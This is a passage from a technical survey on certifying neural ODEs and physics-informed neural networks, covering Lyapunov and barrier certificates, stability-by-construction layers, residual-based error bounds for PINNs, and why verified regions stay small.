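Their program still excludes a hole, although its radius is only 10⁻⁶, two to four orders of magnitude smaller than with other verifiers. Their stated goal is stability throughout a chosen domain, which they do not require to be a sublevel set or invariant. A cautious reader should therefore claim convergence only for trajectories that start in the largest sublevel set inside the domain, and only to the neighbourhood of the hole unless a linearised argument completes the proof.

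When a system has random disturbances, a stability certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of convergence rather than a guarantee. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, add noise to the reversed Van der Pol oscillator. If the Lyapunov function V decreases on average throughout the sublevel set V < c, a trajectory starting at x₀ converges with a probability of at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. This bound is close to 1 near the equilibrium and falls to 0 at the edge of the set.

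Su and colleagues use a quadratic function near the equilibrium, because their neural network fails the conditions there, and the network further out. They prove with dReal that the quadratic function decreases up to the level c = 0.33. A second check raises this to 2.32, which makes the certified ellipse seven times as large. The network, which extends the region further, is a PINN trained on a version of Zubov's equation, whose solution is less than 1 exactly on the region of attraction. Su and colleagues expect both the training data and the verification to remain difficult for systems with many variables.

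### Invariant sets and barrier functions

Invariance is easier to prove than convergence. A closed set with a smooth boundary is invariant if the rate of change does not point outwards at any state on that boundary. Mitio Nagumo proved this in 1942 for equations with unique solutions, which include neural ODEs with the usual activation functions.

The interval [−1.5, 1.5] has two boundary points. At x = 1.5 the single neuron's rate of change is 1.5 − 1.810 = −0.310, and at x = −1.5 it is +0.310. Both point inwards, so the interval is invariant. This proof needs two evaluations instead of the four boxes and avoids the difficulty at the equilibrium. However, it does not show how the state moves inside the interval, where a different model with the same boundary values could settle at an equilibrium other than 0.

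A barrier function describes the limits with a single number. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. A common condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some α > 0. It implies that h is at least h(0)e^(−αt) at every later time, so h never becomes negative. The state may approach the edge, but only at a speed that drops to zero as it gets there. Suppose a battery must stay below 60 °C, and take h = 60 − T and α = 0.1 per minute. The condition lets the battery warm by up to 3.5 degrees a minute at 25 °C but only by 0.5 degrees a minute at 55 °C. A controller can enforce this limit from moment to moment.

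A barrier based on the pendulum's energy can prove the first section's claim that a pendulum released within 30 degrees never swings beyond 40. Let h be the energy of a pendulum at rest at 40 degrees minus the current energy E. Then dh/dt = cω², which is never negative, so h never decreases. If a pendulum one metre long starts within 30 degrees at a speed of at most 1.4 radians per second, h starts at or above zero and stays there, so the pendulum never swings beyond 40 degrees. This barrier was easy to find because the formula for a pendulum's energy is known, but a learned model usually comes without an energy formula.

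### FI-ODE and its successors

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) train neural ODEs to keep a chosen set invariant, then prove that they do. The set is a sublevel set of a function V, so they must show that V does not increase at any state on the set's boundary. They place a grid of points on the boundary and use CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, to bound dV/dt in a small box around each point. The boxes cover the whole boundary, and the proof does not require computing any trajectories.

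They also want the set to remain invariant if the system's physical parameters are slightly wrong. For this, the bounds have to hold for every parameter value in a range as well as every state in each box. In image classification, where the image plays the role of the parameters, they use a formula instead. If the image can change by at most ε, it is enough that

dV/dt ≤ −ε L_V L_f

on the edge, where L_V limits how steeply V can vary and L_f limits how strongly the rate of change responds to the image.

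Their main test is a planar model of a Segway, which falls over without active control. The model's equations are known, and the network is the controller. They chose 1,000 states inside the set to be as difficult as possible, and started the Segway from them with nominal parameters and with the worst parameters they could find within 2 per cent of nominal.

| Training method | Stayed inside, nominal parameters | Stayed inside, worst parameters found | Invariance proved for |
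|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.0% | 50.4% | neither |
| Lyapunov training on uniform samples | 90.2% | 52.6% | neither |
| With samples concentrated on the edge | 100% | 68.9% | nominal parameters |
| With worst-case parameters in training | 100% | 97.8% | nominal parameters |
| With both | 100% | 100% | all parameters within 2% |

The middle rows show that a valid certificate can have a narrow scope. With samples concentrated on the edge, the controller has a proof of invariance and succeeds in every trial at the nominal parameters, but it fails in almost a third of the trials when the parameters change by at most 2 per cent.

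In the image experiments, the invariant set contains the states that give the correct label. Huang and colleagues certified 95.8 per cent of handwritten digits against changes with a total size (Euclidean norm) of 0.1, and 81.7 per cent at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they certified 42.3 per cent at a size of 0.141, although the model still classified 67.5 per cent correctly under the attacks they tried. Another model classified 74.8 per cent correctly under attack, but they could not certify any of its images because the network was too irregular for the available bounds.

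In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue that a region fixed in advance constrains the model too much in some places and too little in others, which reduces accuracy. Their classifier, Zubov-Net, learns a Lyapunov function for each class and uses Zubov's equation to match the region each function describes to the model's actual region of attraction. They prove that minimising their training losses guarantees the match. But training evaluates the losses only at sampled points, so applying the theorem to a particular trained network would still require a check over the whole region.

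### Invariance under the solver map

All the proofs above concern the flow. A solver moves in jumps, and a jump can carry the state across a boundary that no exact trajectory crosses. Euler's method turns the single neuron into the map

next state = x + h(x − 2 tanh x)

Near zero, each step multiplies x by about 1 − h, so the equilibrium is unstable for the solver map when h is greater than 2. With h = 2.5, the computed state settles into a false cycle between about 0.58 and −0.58, although the interval [−1.5, 1.5] is still invariant at this step size. With h = 6, the interval is no longer invariant. A state of 0.75 jumps to −2.37, beyond the unstable equilibrium at −1.915, and the computed values then diverge to minus infinity.

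These steps are far too long for such a slow equation, but stiff systems produce the same effect at ordinary step sizes, as Rychlik's example did. Proving invariance for the solver map itself avoids this problem. For any h up to 1, the map above never decreases as x increases, so its extreme values on [−1.5, 1.5] occur at the ends. The ends move inwards by 0.31h, so the interval is invariant for Euler's method at all these step sizes. With several variables, the check usually has to cover the whole set, because a long step can jump from the interior to a point outside without landing on the boundary. To prove stability for a solver map, a program checks that each step lowers V, instead of checking the sign of dV/dt.

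### Stability by construction

The methods so far train a model and then try to prove something about it. A different approach builds the proof into the network. Gaurav Manek and Zico Kolter introduced it in 2019 with a projection layer, a final step that corrects the output of an ordinary network f₀. A second network supplies a function V that is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, and the corrected law is

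f = f₀ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V · f₀ + αV) / |∇V|²

The ReLU term is the amount by which f₀ violates the condition dV/dt ≤ −αV. If f₀ meets the condition, the term is zero and the layer leaves f₀ unchanged. Otherwise, the layer subtracts just enough of ∇V to satisfy the condition. V is then a Lyapunov function for the corrected law regardless of what the networks have learned, so no solver has to search for violations.

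In the first section, the learned law dx/dt = +0.01x had the wrong sign. With V = x² and α = 0.02, the layer changes it to dx/dt = −0.01x, which happens to be the true law. With α = 0.2, it would give dx/dt = −0.1x, which is also stable but decays ten times too fast. The layer guarantees stability, but accuracy still depends on the data and on α.

A more serious limitation is that every trajectory of the corrected model converges, wherever it starts, whereas many real systems recover only from limited disturbances. In the single-neuron example, with V = x²/2 and α = 0.1, the layer changes the rate at x = 3 from +1.01 to −0.15, so a state that should diverge returns to zero. Harting and colleagues show that the problem is general. If the edge of a bounded region of attraction is a level set of V, then V stays constant along the true motion on that edge, but the layer forces V to decrease.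 The model must therefore be wrong there unless V is extremely steep.

Their own model keeps the idea of a projection and changes the target. Let v be the direction of ∇V, scaled to length 1, and let w be a third learned function that is positive except at the equilibrium. The new layer discards the part of f₀ that points along v and replaces it:

f = f₀ − v(v · f₀) − v w(1 − V²)

Along trajectories this gives

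dV/dt = −|∇V| w(1 − V²)

which is a variant of Zubov's equation. V falls where it is less than 1, stays constant where it equals 1 and rises where it is greater. The region of attraction is therefore exactly the set of states with V < 1. In one dimension V and w determine the whole law, and V = (x/1.915)² with a suitable w reproduces the single neuron with its two unstable equilibria. Harting and colleagues designed the networks so that V has no flat spots apart from the equilibrium, since the state could otherwise get stuck. They also prove that such a layer can approximate any sufficiently smooth law with an exponentially stable equilibrium, if the networks for V and w are flexible enough. Whether the networks they used are flexible enough remains open.

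The model was tested on three systems, each with two state variables: the reversed Van der Pol oscillator at two values of its parameter μ (a higher μ makes it stiffer), and a pair of coupled power generators. The comparison method, sum of squares, searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree six. This method needs the exact equations, while the neural model learns from sampled trajectories. Accuracy is the share of test states that each method correctly placed inside or outside the true region of attraction.

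| System | Accuracy, neural model | Accuracy, sum of squares | States placed inside that truly converge, neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 98.8% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 97.9% | 84.8% | 99.3% |
| Two generators | 96.5% | 64.8% | 96.7% |

Sum of squares missed much of the true region, especially for the generators, but it never included a diverging state. The neural model included diverging states for two of the three systems. In the generator test, about one in 30 of the states it included lies on a trajectory that diverges in the true system. The proof that the model's trajectories converge from those states is still correct, because it concerns the learned law, not the true system.

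The model's flexibility also made it less accurate in one test. On the generators, its average trajectory error was 0.162, compared with 0.075 for the model of Manek and Kolter. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to the generators' law makes every trajectory converge, so the older model loses little accuracy by assuming convergence. That assumption is badly wrong for the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 1, where the average error was 0.018 for the new model and 0.603 for the older one.

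## Error bounds for physics-informed neural networks

The certificates in the previous section mostly concern dynamics that a network has learned. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) instead approximates the solution to known equations, so a useful certificate bounds the distance between the network's output and the exact solution. Even a very small training loss does not provide this bound.

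### Residual and error

The error of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) is the distance between its output and the true solution, and the residual is the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the equation. Training controls neither the error nor the residual between the sampled points, where the residual can be large. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested a published PINN for the diffusion–sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread through groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 in 10,000 random samples, but 21.09 in a million.

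A residual that is small everywhere can still go with a large error. Suppose the equation is du/dt = u with a starting value of 0, so that the exact solution stays at 0. The curve

û(t) = 0.001 (e^t − 1)

starts correctly and has a residual of exactly 0.001 at every moment, but by t = 10 it has reached 22. For du/dt = −u, the corresponding curve is 0.001 (1 − e^(−t)). It also has a residual of 0.001 throughout, and it never gets further than 0.001 from the solution.

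### The growth estimate

Let E(t) be the size of the error at time t, and suppose that the residual never exceeds ε. The exact solution changes at the rate f(t, u), and the network's curve at the rate f(t, û) plus the residual. If the two values of f differ by at most L times the distance between û and u, then

dE/dt ≤ L E + ε

Multiplying by e^(−Lt) and integrating from 0 to T gives

E(T) ≤ e^(LT) E(0) + ε (e^(LT) − 1)/L

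The second term has the same form as the earlier bound for a neural ODE with a slightly wrong law. With a correct starting value, ε = 0.001, L = 1 and T = 10, the bound is about 22, which is useless for a quantity that stays near 1. The bound passes 0.1 at t = 4.6, and training the network to a residual ten times smaller delays this only to t = 6.9.

The bound is much tighter if the equation contracts at rate 1, meaning that the distance between any two solutions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). The derivation can then use −1 in place of L, and the error stays below 0.001 for all time. However, L as defined above ignores the sign, so it is 1 for both du/dt = u and du/dt = −u, and a bound based on it would be 22 for both.

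### Bounds computed from a trained network

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, turned the estimate into a procedure for trained PINNs. They replace the single worst residual with a function δ(s) that limits the residual at each time s:

E(T) ≤ e^(LT) E(0) + ∫₀ᵀ e^(L(T−s)) δ(s) ds

The exponential inside the integral bounds how much an error introduced at time s can grow by time T. The right-hand side depends only on the equation and the network, so computing it doesn't require the exact solution.

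The bound for linear equations replaces the Lipschitz constant L with a constant α that can be negative, and includes an overall factor β. The first test was dx/dt = −2x over two time units. A constant residual would contribute up to 27 times its size to the bound with L = 2, but only about half its size with α = −2 and β = 1. The computed bound was slightly above the true error.

Hillebrecht and Unger's second test was a pendulum on a cart, with four state variables. The PINN predicted the motion over steps of 0.08 seconds, each from a given starting state, and the bound stayed above the measured error. Most of the bound came from small errors in the PINN's starting values. These results do not cover long predictions in which each step starts from the previous step's output. For systems with a large L, they suggest observing the real state from time to time and restarting the estimate.

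The theorem is rigorous, but the program that applies it is not, because it takes L to be the largest value found at the training points. Hillebrecht and Unger warn that too few points can make L too small and invalidate the bound. Tanaka and Yatabe raise the same objection to residual-based certificates in general and add that programs often ignore rounding errors and the error in computing the integral.

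The linear version also contains a mistake. Hillebrecht and Unger state that β can be 1 whenever the system's matrix is diagonalisable, with α set by the slowest-decaying eigenvalue. Small swings of the one-metre pendulum with light friction meet this condition and shrink by about 5 per cent a second. But an error of 0.1 radians in the angle becomes an error of about 0.3 radians per second in the speed half a second later. Measured as ordinary distance in angle and speed, the error has tripled. The scalar test is unaffected, but a system with several variables generally needs a larger β or better-chosen coordinates.

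Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, replace L with a one-sided constant μ, which satisfies

(f(t, u) − f(t, v)) · (u − v) ≤ μ |u − v|²

for all states u and v in a chosen region. This constant measures only how fast two solutions can separate, so it is negative when they approach each other. It is never larger than L, and it works for systems of any size. Both the PINN's curve and the exact solution must stay inside the region, so the certificate has to stop if the solution might leave.

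For the pendulum, the error bound depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. For small swings measured in angle and speed, μ is about +4.4 per second, and a residual of 0.001 gives a bound of more than 10¹⁵ after ten seconds. Multiplying the angle by √(g/L), where L is now the length of the rod, makes the squared distance proportional to energy. In these coordinates μ is zero, and a residual of the same size gives a bound of 0.01 after ten seconds. For a nonlinear system, finding good coordinates is much like finding a Lyapunov function.

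Huseynov and colleagues also derive lower bounds, which prove that a PINN's error is at least a certain size. A small gap between the lower and upper bounds shows that neither is very loose. But the general lower bound relies on an error in the starting value that the residual cannot cancel, so it gives no information about a PINN built to start at the exact value. They avoid this problem for linear systems by using the direction of the residual as well as its size.

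### Bounding the residual over a whole domain

These error bounds need a limit on the residual that also holds between the sample points. Eiras and colleagues compute one for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time. They require the network to satisfy the initial condition, the boundary conditions and the equation itself within stated tolerances at every point.

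The residual contains derivatives of the network, so ∂-CROWN extends the CROWN method from the previous section by bounding the network's first and second derivatives between linear functions. It then repeatedly splits the piece of the domain where the certified bound is furthest from the largest value found by sampling. The table gives the largest squared residual for four PINNs.

| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of a million samples | Certified bound | Computing time |
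|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (simplified fluid flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The bounds are tight enough to be informative, but computing them took days or weeks on a laptop, while training the Burgers network took 13 minutes. With a limit of 10,000 seconds on the Burgers equation, plain interval arithmetic gave a far looser bound than ∂-CROWN, 2,780 compared with 13. Eiras and colleagues expect looser bounds for equations with higher derivatives and for larger networks.

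A long check may still be worthwhile for a network that many people will use. The diffusion–sorption PINN makes a prediction in about 0.003 seconds, while a conventional solver takes a minute. But the certificate bounds only the residual, and Eiras and colleagues state that it gives no formal guarantee about the error. In their Burgers experiment, the residual and the error fell together during training. But the Allen–Cahn network had an average error of only about 0.008 despite its large maximum residual, so a user cannot infer one from the other.

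### Enclosing the solution between two curves

Tanaka and Yatabe bound the solution directly, for equations with a single state variable. For du/dt = f(t, u) with starting value a, they look for a lower curve p and an upper curve q such that

dp/dt ≤ f(t, p) and p(0) ≤ a
dq/dt ≥ f(t, q) and q(0) ≥ a

Mathematicians call p a sub-solution and q a super-solution. If p never exceeds q and f is continuous between them, a solution stays between the two curves for the whole period. If that solution reached the upper curve from below, q would be rising at least as fast as the solution at that point, so the solution could not cross it. The full proof first widens the gap slightly to handle equal slopes. Each of the three test equations has only one solution, so the curves enclose it.

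The growth estimate is a special case. If a PINN for du/dt = −u starts correctly and has a residual of at most 0.001, then shifting its output up and down by a constant 0.001 gives valid upper and lower curves. For du/dt = u, the distance from the output to each curve has to grow like 0.001 (e^t − 1). If an equation amplifies errors at some times and shrinks them at others, the gap between the curves can widen and narrow accordingly.

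The first test equation, the logistic equation for population growth, behaves in this way:

du/dt = u (1 − u/2), u(0) = 0.5

The solution rises from 0.5 towards 2 over ten time units. The slope of the right-hand side with respect to u is 1 − u, so errors grow until u reaches 1, at t = 1.1, and shrink after that. For a PINN with a residual of at most 0.001, the formula with L = 1 gives an error bound of 22, and a one-sided constant of 0.5 reduces it to 0.29. If we instead use the changing slope along the solution, the error hardly exceeds 0.0018. This last calculation is not in the paper and ignores terms in the square of the error, but it shows how much a constant growth rate can overstate the error.

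The method first trains an ordinary PINN and then two further networks, whose outputs always lie between zero and a chosen tolerance. Subtracting one output from the PINN's curve gives the lower curve p, and adding the other gives the upper curve q. The two cannot cross, and neither is ever further from the PINN's curve than the tolerance. Training penalises a smoothed version of the largest violation of the inequalities. Because of the smoothing, a curve that only just satisfies the inequalities still incurs a small penalty, so training favours curves that leave a margin for the times between samples. Tanaka and Yatabe could not obtain valid curves without the smoothing.

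A separate program then tries to prove the inequalities. It divides the period into 100 intervals and uses interval arithmetic to enclose dp/dt − f(t, p) and dq/dt − f(t, q) on each one. If an enclosure has the required sign, the inequality holds throughout that interval. If it has the opposite sign, the program rejects the curve. If it contains both signs, the program cuts the interval in two and tries again, up to a set depth.

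### Failed training and measured widths

The logistic equation has an exact formula for its solution, yet Tanaka and Yatabe report that ordinary PINN training on it "frequently failed". In 100 trials at each setting, many curves got stuck far from the solution. One likely cause is the second equilibrium at u = 0. A curve that drops quickly to 0 and stays there satisfies the equation at nearly every sampled time, so its average residual can be small.

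They add a penalty when the average slope of f with respect to u is positive along the curve. The slope is +1 at u = 0 and −1 at the correct equilibrium, u = 2. Nearly all runs succeeded when the penalty's weight was at least about 0.022. The remedy assumes the true solution is stable. If it is unstable, the penalty could push training towards a wrong answer, though the interval check would still reject the resulting curves.

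The second test was a logistic equation whose coefficients change over time. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the two curves passed the check at the end of training.

| Tolerance on each side | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 1/32 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/64 | 0 | 97 | 99 | 82 | 41 |

The full width of an enclosure is less than twice the tolerance, so the tightest ones in the table are less than 0.031 wide. A larger network did not always help, probably because it was harder to train.

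The third equation, du/dt = t² + u² with u(0) = 0, has a solution that becomes infinite shortly after t = 2. Tanaka and Yatabe wrote u as φ/(2 − t) and enclosed the better-behaved φ up to t = 1.9375, which proves that u is still finite at that time. From there, they used the simpler equation du/dt = u², whose solution grows more slowly, to find an upper limit on the time at which u becomes infinite. With a tolerance of 1/16 on φ, they proved that this happens between 1.9375 and 2.005. The lower limit is the time they chose for the end of the trained curves. Close to that time, dividing by 2 − t magnifies the tolerance to about 1 in u.

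Training took between 30 seconds and 5 minutes on a workstation for the first network, and 3 to 15 minutes for the other two. The check usually took a few seconds. It is much faster than ∂-CROWN, partly because it covers only one input, time, and only first derivatives. For equations this small, the validated integration described earlier could enclose the solution without a neural network. The new method is more useful to someone who already has a PINN and wants to certify its output.

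### Extending the bound to all time

The two curves end at a time T, but holding each at its final value can sometimes extend the bound to all later times. The lower curve remains valid if the rate of change at p(T) is zero or positive at time T and never later falls below its value at T. The upper curve remains valid if the rate at q(T) is zero or negative at time T and never later rises above its value at T. The solution then stays between p(T) and q(T), by the boundary test for an invariant set from the previous section.

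For the logistic equation, f does not depend on time, so only the signs matter. The bound extends to all time if the lower curve ends between 0 and 2 and the upper curve ends at or above 2. An upper curve that ended at 1.9999 would lie above the exact solution at t = 10 (about 1.9997), but the solution would later exceed it.

TorchLean's *ODE Corridor Enclosures* contains versions of both enclosure theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. These versions assume that the inequalities hold exactly over the real numbers, so the interval program still has to prove the inequalities for each network. They also assume that a modified equation, in which the state cannot leave the gap between the curves, has a solution.

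### Systems and partial differential equations

In one dimension, a solution has to cross a curve to get past it, but with several state variables it can go around, so separate upper and lower curves for each variable work directly only if the system preserves order. Mixed monotonicity offers an alternative, but it would bring back the loose boxes of the reachability tools. Tanaka and Yatabe leave wider classes of equations to future work. For systems of ordinary differential equations, the one-sided bound of Huseynov and colleagues is more general. In *Taylor-Model Physics-Informed Neural Networks (PINNs) for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Nagesh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary PINNs lose accuracy on a harder task, in which a single network has to cover a range of parameters, starting states and times.

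According to Huseynov and colleagues, Hillebrecht and Unger extended their approach to the partial differential equations for heat flow, transport and fluid motion (the Navier–Stokes equations). *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) develops ways to estimate the constants that this approach needs in engineering problems, and applies them to slow viscous flow. If a program only estimates those constants, the resulting error bound is also an estimate, as it was with L.

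*Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) combines known stability theorems for the equations with rigorous bounds on the network and its derivatives to prove a bound on the solution error, which ∂-CROWN does not provide. The bounds on the network use the L² norm, a kind of average over the domain. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) computes guaranteed values for such norms and includes a PINN among its tests. An average may not be enough for safety, because an error of 1 on one ten-thousandth of a domain of size 1 adds only 0.01 to the L² norm.

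*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) separates two sources of error. Its first certificate covers the difference between the PINN's prediction and the exact solution of a discretised version of the equation. Its second covers the difference between that solution and the solution of the original equation. Readers could mistake the first certificate alone for a bound on the full error.

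For some equations, a small residual guarantees a small error, with no exponential growth in the bound. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) proves this for equations that define Lyapunov functions and for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which gives the lowest cost a controller can achieve from each state. In the simplest Lyapunov case, a function V falls along trajectories at the rate |x|². If a network W is zero at the equilibrium and falls at a rate within 10 per cent of |x|², then adding up its decrease along each converging trajectory shows that W is within 10 per cent of V.

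Liu also shows that a residual bound in one direction is enough to make the approximation W a valid Lyapunov function. In the simple case, if W always falls at a rate of at least |x|²/2, W proves stability even when it is far from V. States near the equilibrium still need the separate argument from the previous section.

All the solution-error bounds here limit the distance to the solution of the stated equation, which may be wrong for the physical system. Suppose an engineer certifies a PINN to within 0.001 for the pendulum with friction c = 0.1, but the real pendulum has c = 0.2. The PINN predicts that small swings keep 61 per cent of their size after ten seconds, which is correct for the equation, but the real pendulum's swings keep only 37 per cent.

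## What a guarantee over a bounded region leaves open

A certificate proves that the one-neuron model dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x) converges from every starting state in [−1.5, 1.5]. Outside that interval, a trajectory starting at 1.7 also converges, but one starting at 2 grows without limit. The certificate is correct, but it doesn't distinguish between these two states. Most certificates for learned models cover a bounded region like this one, and it is easy to misread exactly where the region ends.

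### The edge of the verified region

A program can prove that a Lyapunov function V decreases everywhere in a box, and trajectories that start in the box can still leave it. The following system shows how far they can go:

dx/dt = −x + xy
dy/dt = −y

Every trajectory of this system converges to the origin, and the function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves it. Suppose a program has checked V only on the box from −10 to 10 in each variable, the box Yarbrough and colleagues used for this system. A trajectory that starts inside the box at (1, 10) leaves it after about 0.3 time units and reaches x = 810 before turning back. V falls the whole way, from 100.7 at the start to 14.4 at the furthest point, because ln(1 + x²) grows more slowly than y² shrinks.

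If x were a temperature or pressure with a limit of 10, the system would have failed long before it converged. Nobody would know whether the trajectory returns to the box if the equations were a neural ODE trained on data from inside it.

Restricting the guarantee to a sublevel set of V inside the box removes the problem. On the edge of the box, V is smallest at x = ±10 and y = 0, where it equals ln 101, or about 4.615. The set V ≤ 4.6 therefore lies inside the box, and no trajectory that starts in the set can leave it. This set covers only about 12 per cent of the box, so a claim of stability "on the box" would overstate the certified area about eightfold. A different V might certify more, but no certified set inside this box can contain (1, 10).

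The program must therefore also prove that V exceeds the chosen level everywhere on the boundary of the box. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses a solver to check this condition on the boundary. The solver also checks the shell around a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and a separate bound covers the neighbourhood itself.

### Limits on time, inputs and disturbances

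A certificate is also limited by the time it covers and the conditions it assumes, which a drawing of the region doesn't show. In the cruise-control claim that Sayed and colleagues verified, the car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at 31 to 33 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. For five seconds, the following car has to stay back by at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. Braking to a stop at this rate would take the car in front about 16 seconds, so it is still moving at more than 20 metres per second when the five seconds end. The proof does not cover the rest of the stop or harder braking.

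Disturbances can shrink the safe region or remove it. Adding a constant push d to the one-neuron model gives

dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x) + d

At x = 1.5 the undisturbed rate is −0.310, so [−1.5, 1.5] remains invariant if the push never exceeds 0.31 in either direction. A steady push of 0.3 is within that limit but still prevents convergence to zero, because it moves the equilibrium to about 0.32. With a steady push of 0.4, every state above about 1.35 diverges, including some that the original certificate covers. If the push exceeds 0.533, there is no equilibrium on the positive side, and even a state that starts at zero grows without limit.

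Changed parameters can have the same effect, as the Segway tests showed. A certificate can cover a range of disturbances or parameters if the program treats them as extra variables with their own intervals, but the check requires more computation with each added variable.

### Why verified regions stay small

The main obstacle to a larger region is the number of boxes. Covering the range from −1 to 1 with boxes 0.1 wide takes 20 boxes in each dimension, or 400 boxes for two state variables, 64 million for six and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. A program that checked a million boxes per second would finish the six-variable case in about a minute and the twelve-variable case in about 130 years. Halving the width of the boxes would multiply the twelve-variable time by 4,096.

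The twelve-variable cart-and-pole proof by Sayed and colleagues avoided this number of pieces because its starting set was tiny, and a very narrow set needs few cuts or none. In the cruise-control test, a single calculation without splitting proved the claim for the original, narrower range of speeds, so the team widened the range to make splitting necessary. The cart-and-pole proof needed 32 pieces in its fastest run, the number that halving five of the twelve variables once each would produce. However, because the starting set is so small, the proof covers little more than one trajectory and its immediate neighbours.

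Adaptive splitting saves work where the condition holds by a wide margin, so it helps little when the margin is thin everywhere. Verifiers also trade speed against completeness. Yarbrough and colleagues note that the fast mode of α,β-CROWN can fail to prove a true claim, while its exhaustive mode can be prohibitively slow.

Better training can also produce certificates that are easier to check and cover more states. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, starting with a small box of states. During training, they simulate trajectories from the current estimate of the region of attraction and enlarge the box to include the furthest states that converging trajectories visit. They also choose training states from both inside and outside the estimate, because random samples from the box would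 rarely land inside it. For a cart and pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the box.

Their certified regions had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. When there are many variables, a large volume ratio can come from a much smaller difference in width. A region 7.3 times as wide in each of six directions has about 150,000 times the volume. A region that fills 1 per cent of a four-variable box can still be about a third as wide as the box in each direction, which may be enough for normal operation.

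Li and colleagues also extended α,β-CROWN to bound the derivatives that appear in dV/dt, and their checks ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal's on the systems they could verify. The number of variables still limited what they could verify. With six variables, they proved that one set is invariant but could not complete most of the formal proofs, and they did not formally verify their result for a quadrotor with twelve variables.

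Statistical methods can handle much larger systems, with up to 500 variables in the case of *SCORE* (2026). *SCORE* searches for large values of dV/dt in the region, fits a distribution to the extremes and estimates the highest value that could occur. If this estimate is safely negative, the method certifies the region with high confidence. That confidence depends on assumptions about the sampling and the shape of dV/dt near its maximum. A narrow peak that the search misses could invalidate the result, and such peaks occur in trained networks, including the diffusion–sorption PINN in the previous section.

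### Routes to a global claim

A global certificate would have no edge. One way to get one is to combine a bounded certificate with a separate argument for large states. In the cart-and-pole model, the controller has eight internal variables that obey

dh/dt = −h + tanh(…)

The output of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so an internal variable above 1 always falls and one below −1 always rises. This confines all eight internal variables in the long run, whatever the cart does. The same argument does not apply to the other four variables, because nothing in the equations of motion by itself pulls the cart's position back.

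The argument also depends on the strength of the pull towards zero. The fixed-point attractor, another of the models in those tests, has the law dx/dt = −10⁻⁶x + W tanh(x). If the absolute values of the weights in one row of W add up to 1, the same reasoning shows only that the corresponding variable ends up within a million of zero, whereas the tests started from a box 0.02 wide. Someone would still have to prove convergence throughout the region between, where the box count is highest. The argument cannot work for the one-neuron model, because its large states diverge.

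Stability by construction gives a global result without any search, but the usual design cannot represent a system with several stable equilibria or a limited region of attraction. For example, a lithium-ion battery that gets hot enough heats itself further, but a model of this type would predict that it cools down. Harting and colleagues point out that some later designs allow several stable equilibria but do not give the region of attraction of each one. Their own design gives an exact region, but for only one equilibrium.

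A third route looks for a polynomial Lyapunov function, because efficient methods such as sum of squares can search for one over the whole space. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo showed in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011) that the search can fail however high the degree. Their example is the system at the start of this section. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, give a short argument that also rules out ratios of polynomials:

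1. A trajectory that starts at (k, 2k), with k greater than 1, later passes through (e^(2(k−1)), 2). For k = 5, it goes from (5, 10) to about (2,981, 2).
2. At the starting state, a polynomial V grows no faster than a power of k.
3. A global proof needs V to go to infinity as the state does, so at the later state V grows exponentially with k.
4. For large enough k, V is therefore higher at the later state, although it should have fallen.

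The failure concerns only the global claim. The polynomial x² + y² decreases wherever y is less than 1, so it certifies any disc around the origin with a radius below 1.

Ahmadi and El Khadir also proved that the search eventually succeeds for asymptotically stable polynomial systems that are homogeneous, meaning that every term on the right-hand side has the same degree. Every such system has a Lyapunov function that is a polynomial divided by a power of x₁² + … + xₙ², and semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimisation, can find one. The degree this polynomial needs cannot be bounded using only the number of variables and the degree of the system, so a search that has found nothing so far does not show that the system is unstable.

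The division is necessary. Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that a plain polynomial would always be enough for homogeneous systems, and Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a cubic system in two variables. In terms of the distance r from the equilibrium and the angle θ, it is

dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ)
dθ/dt = r²

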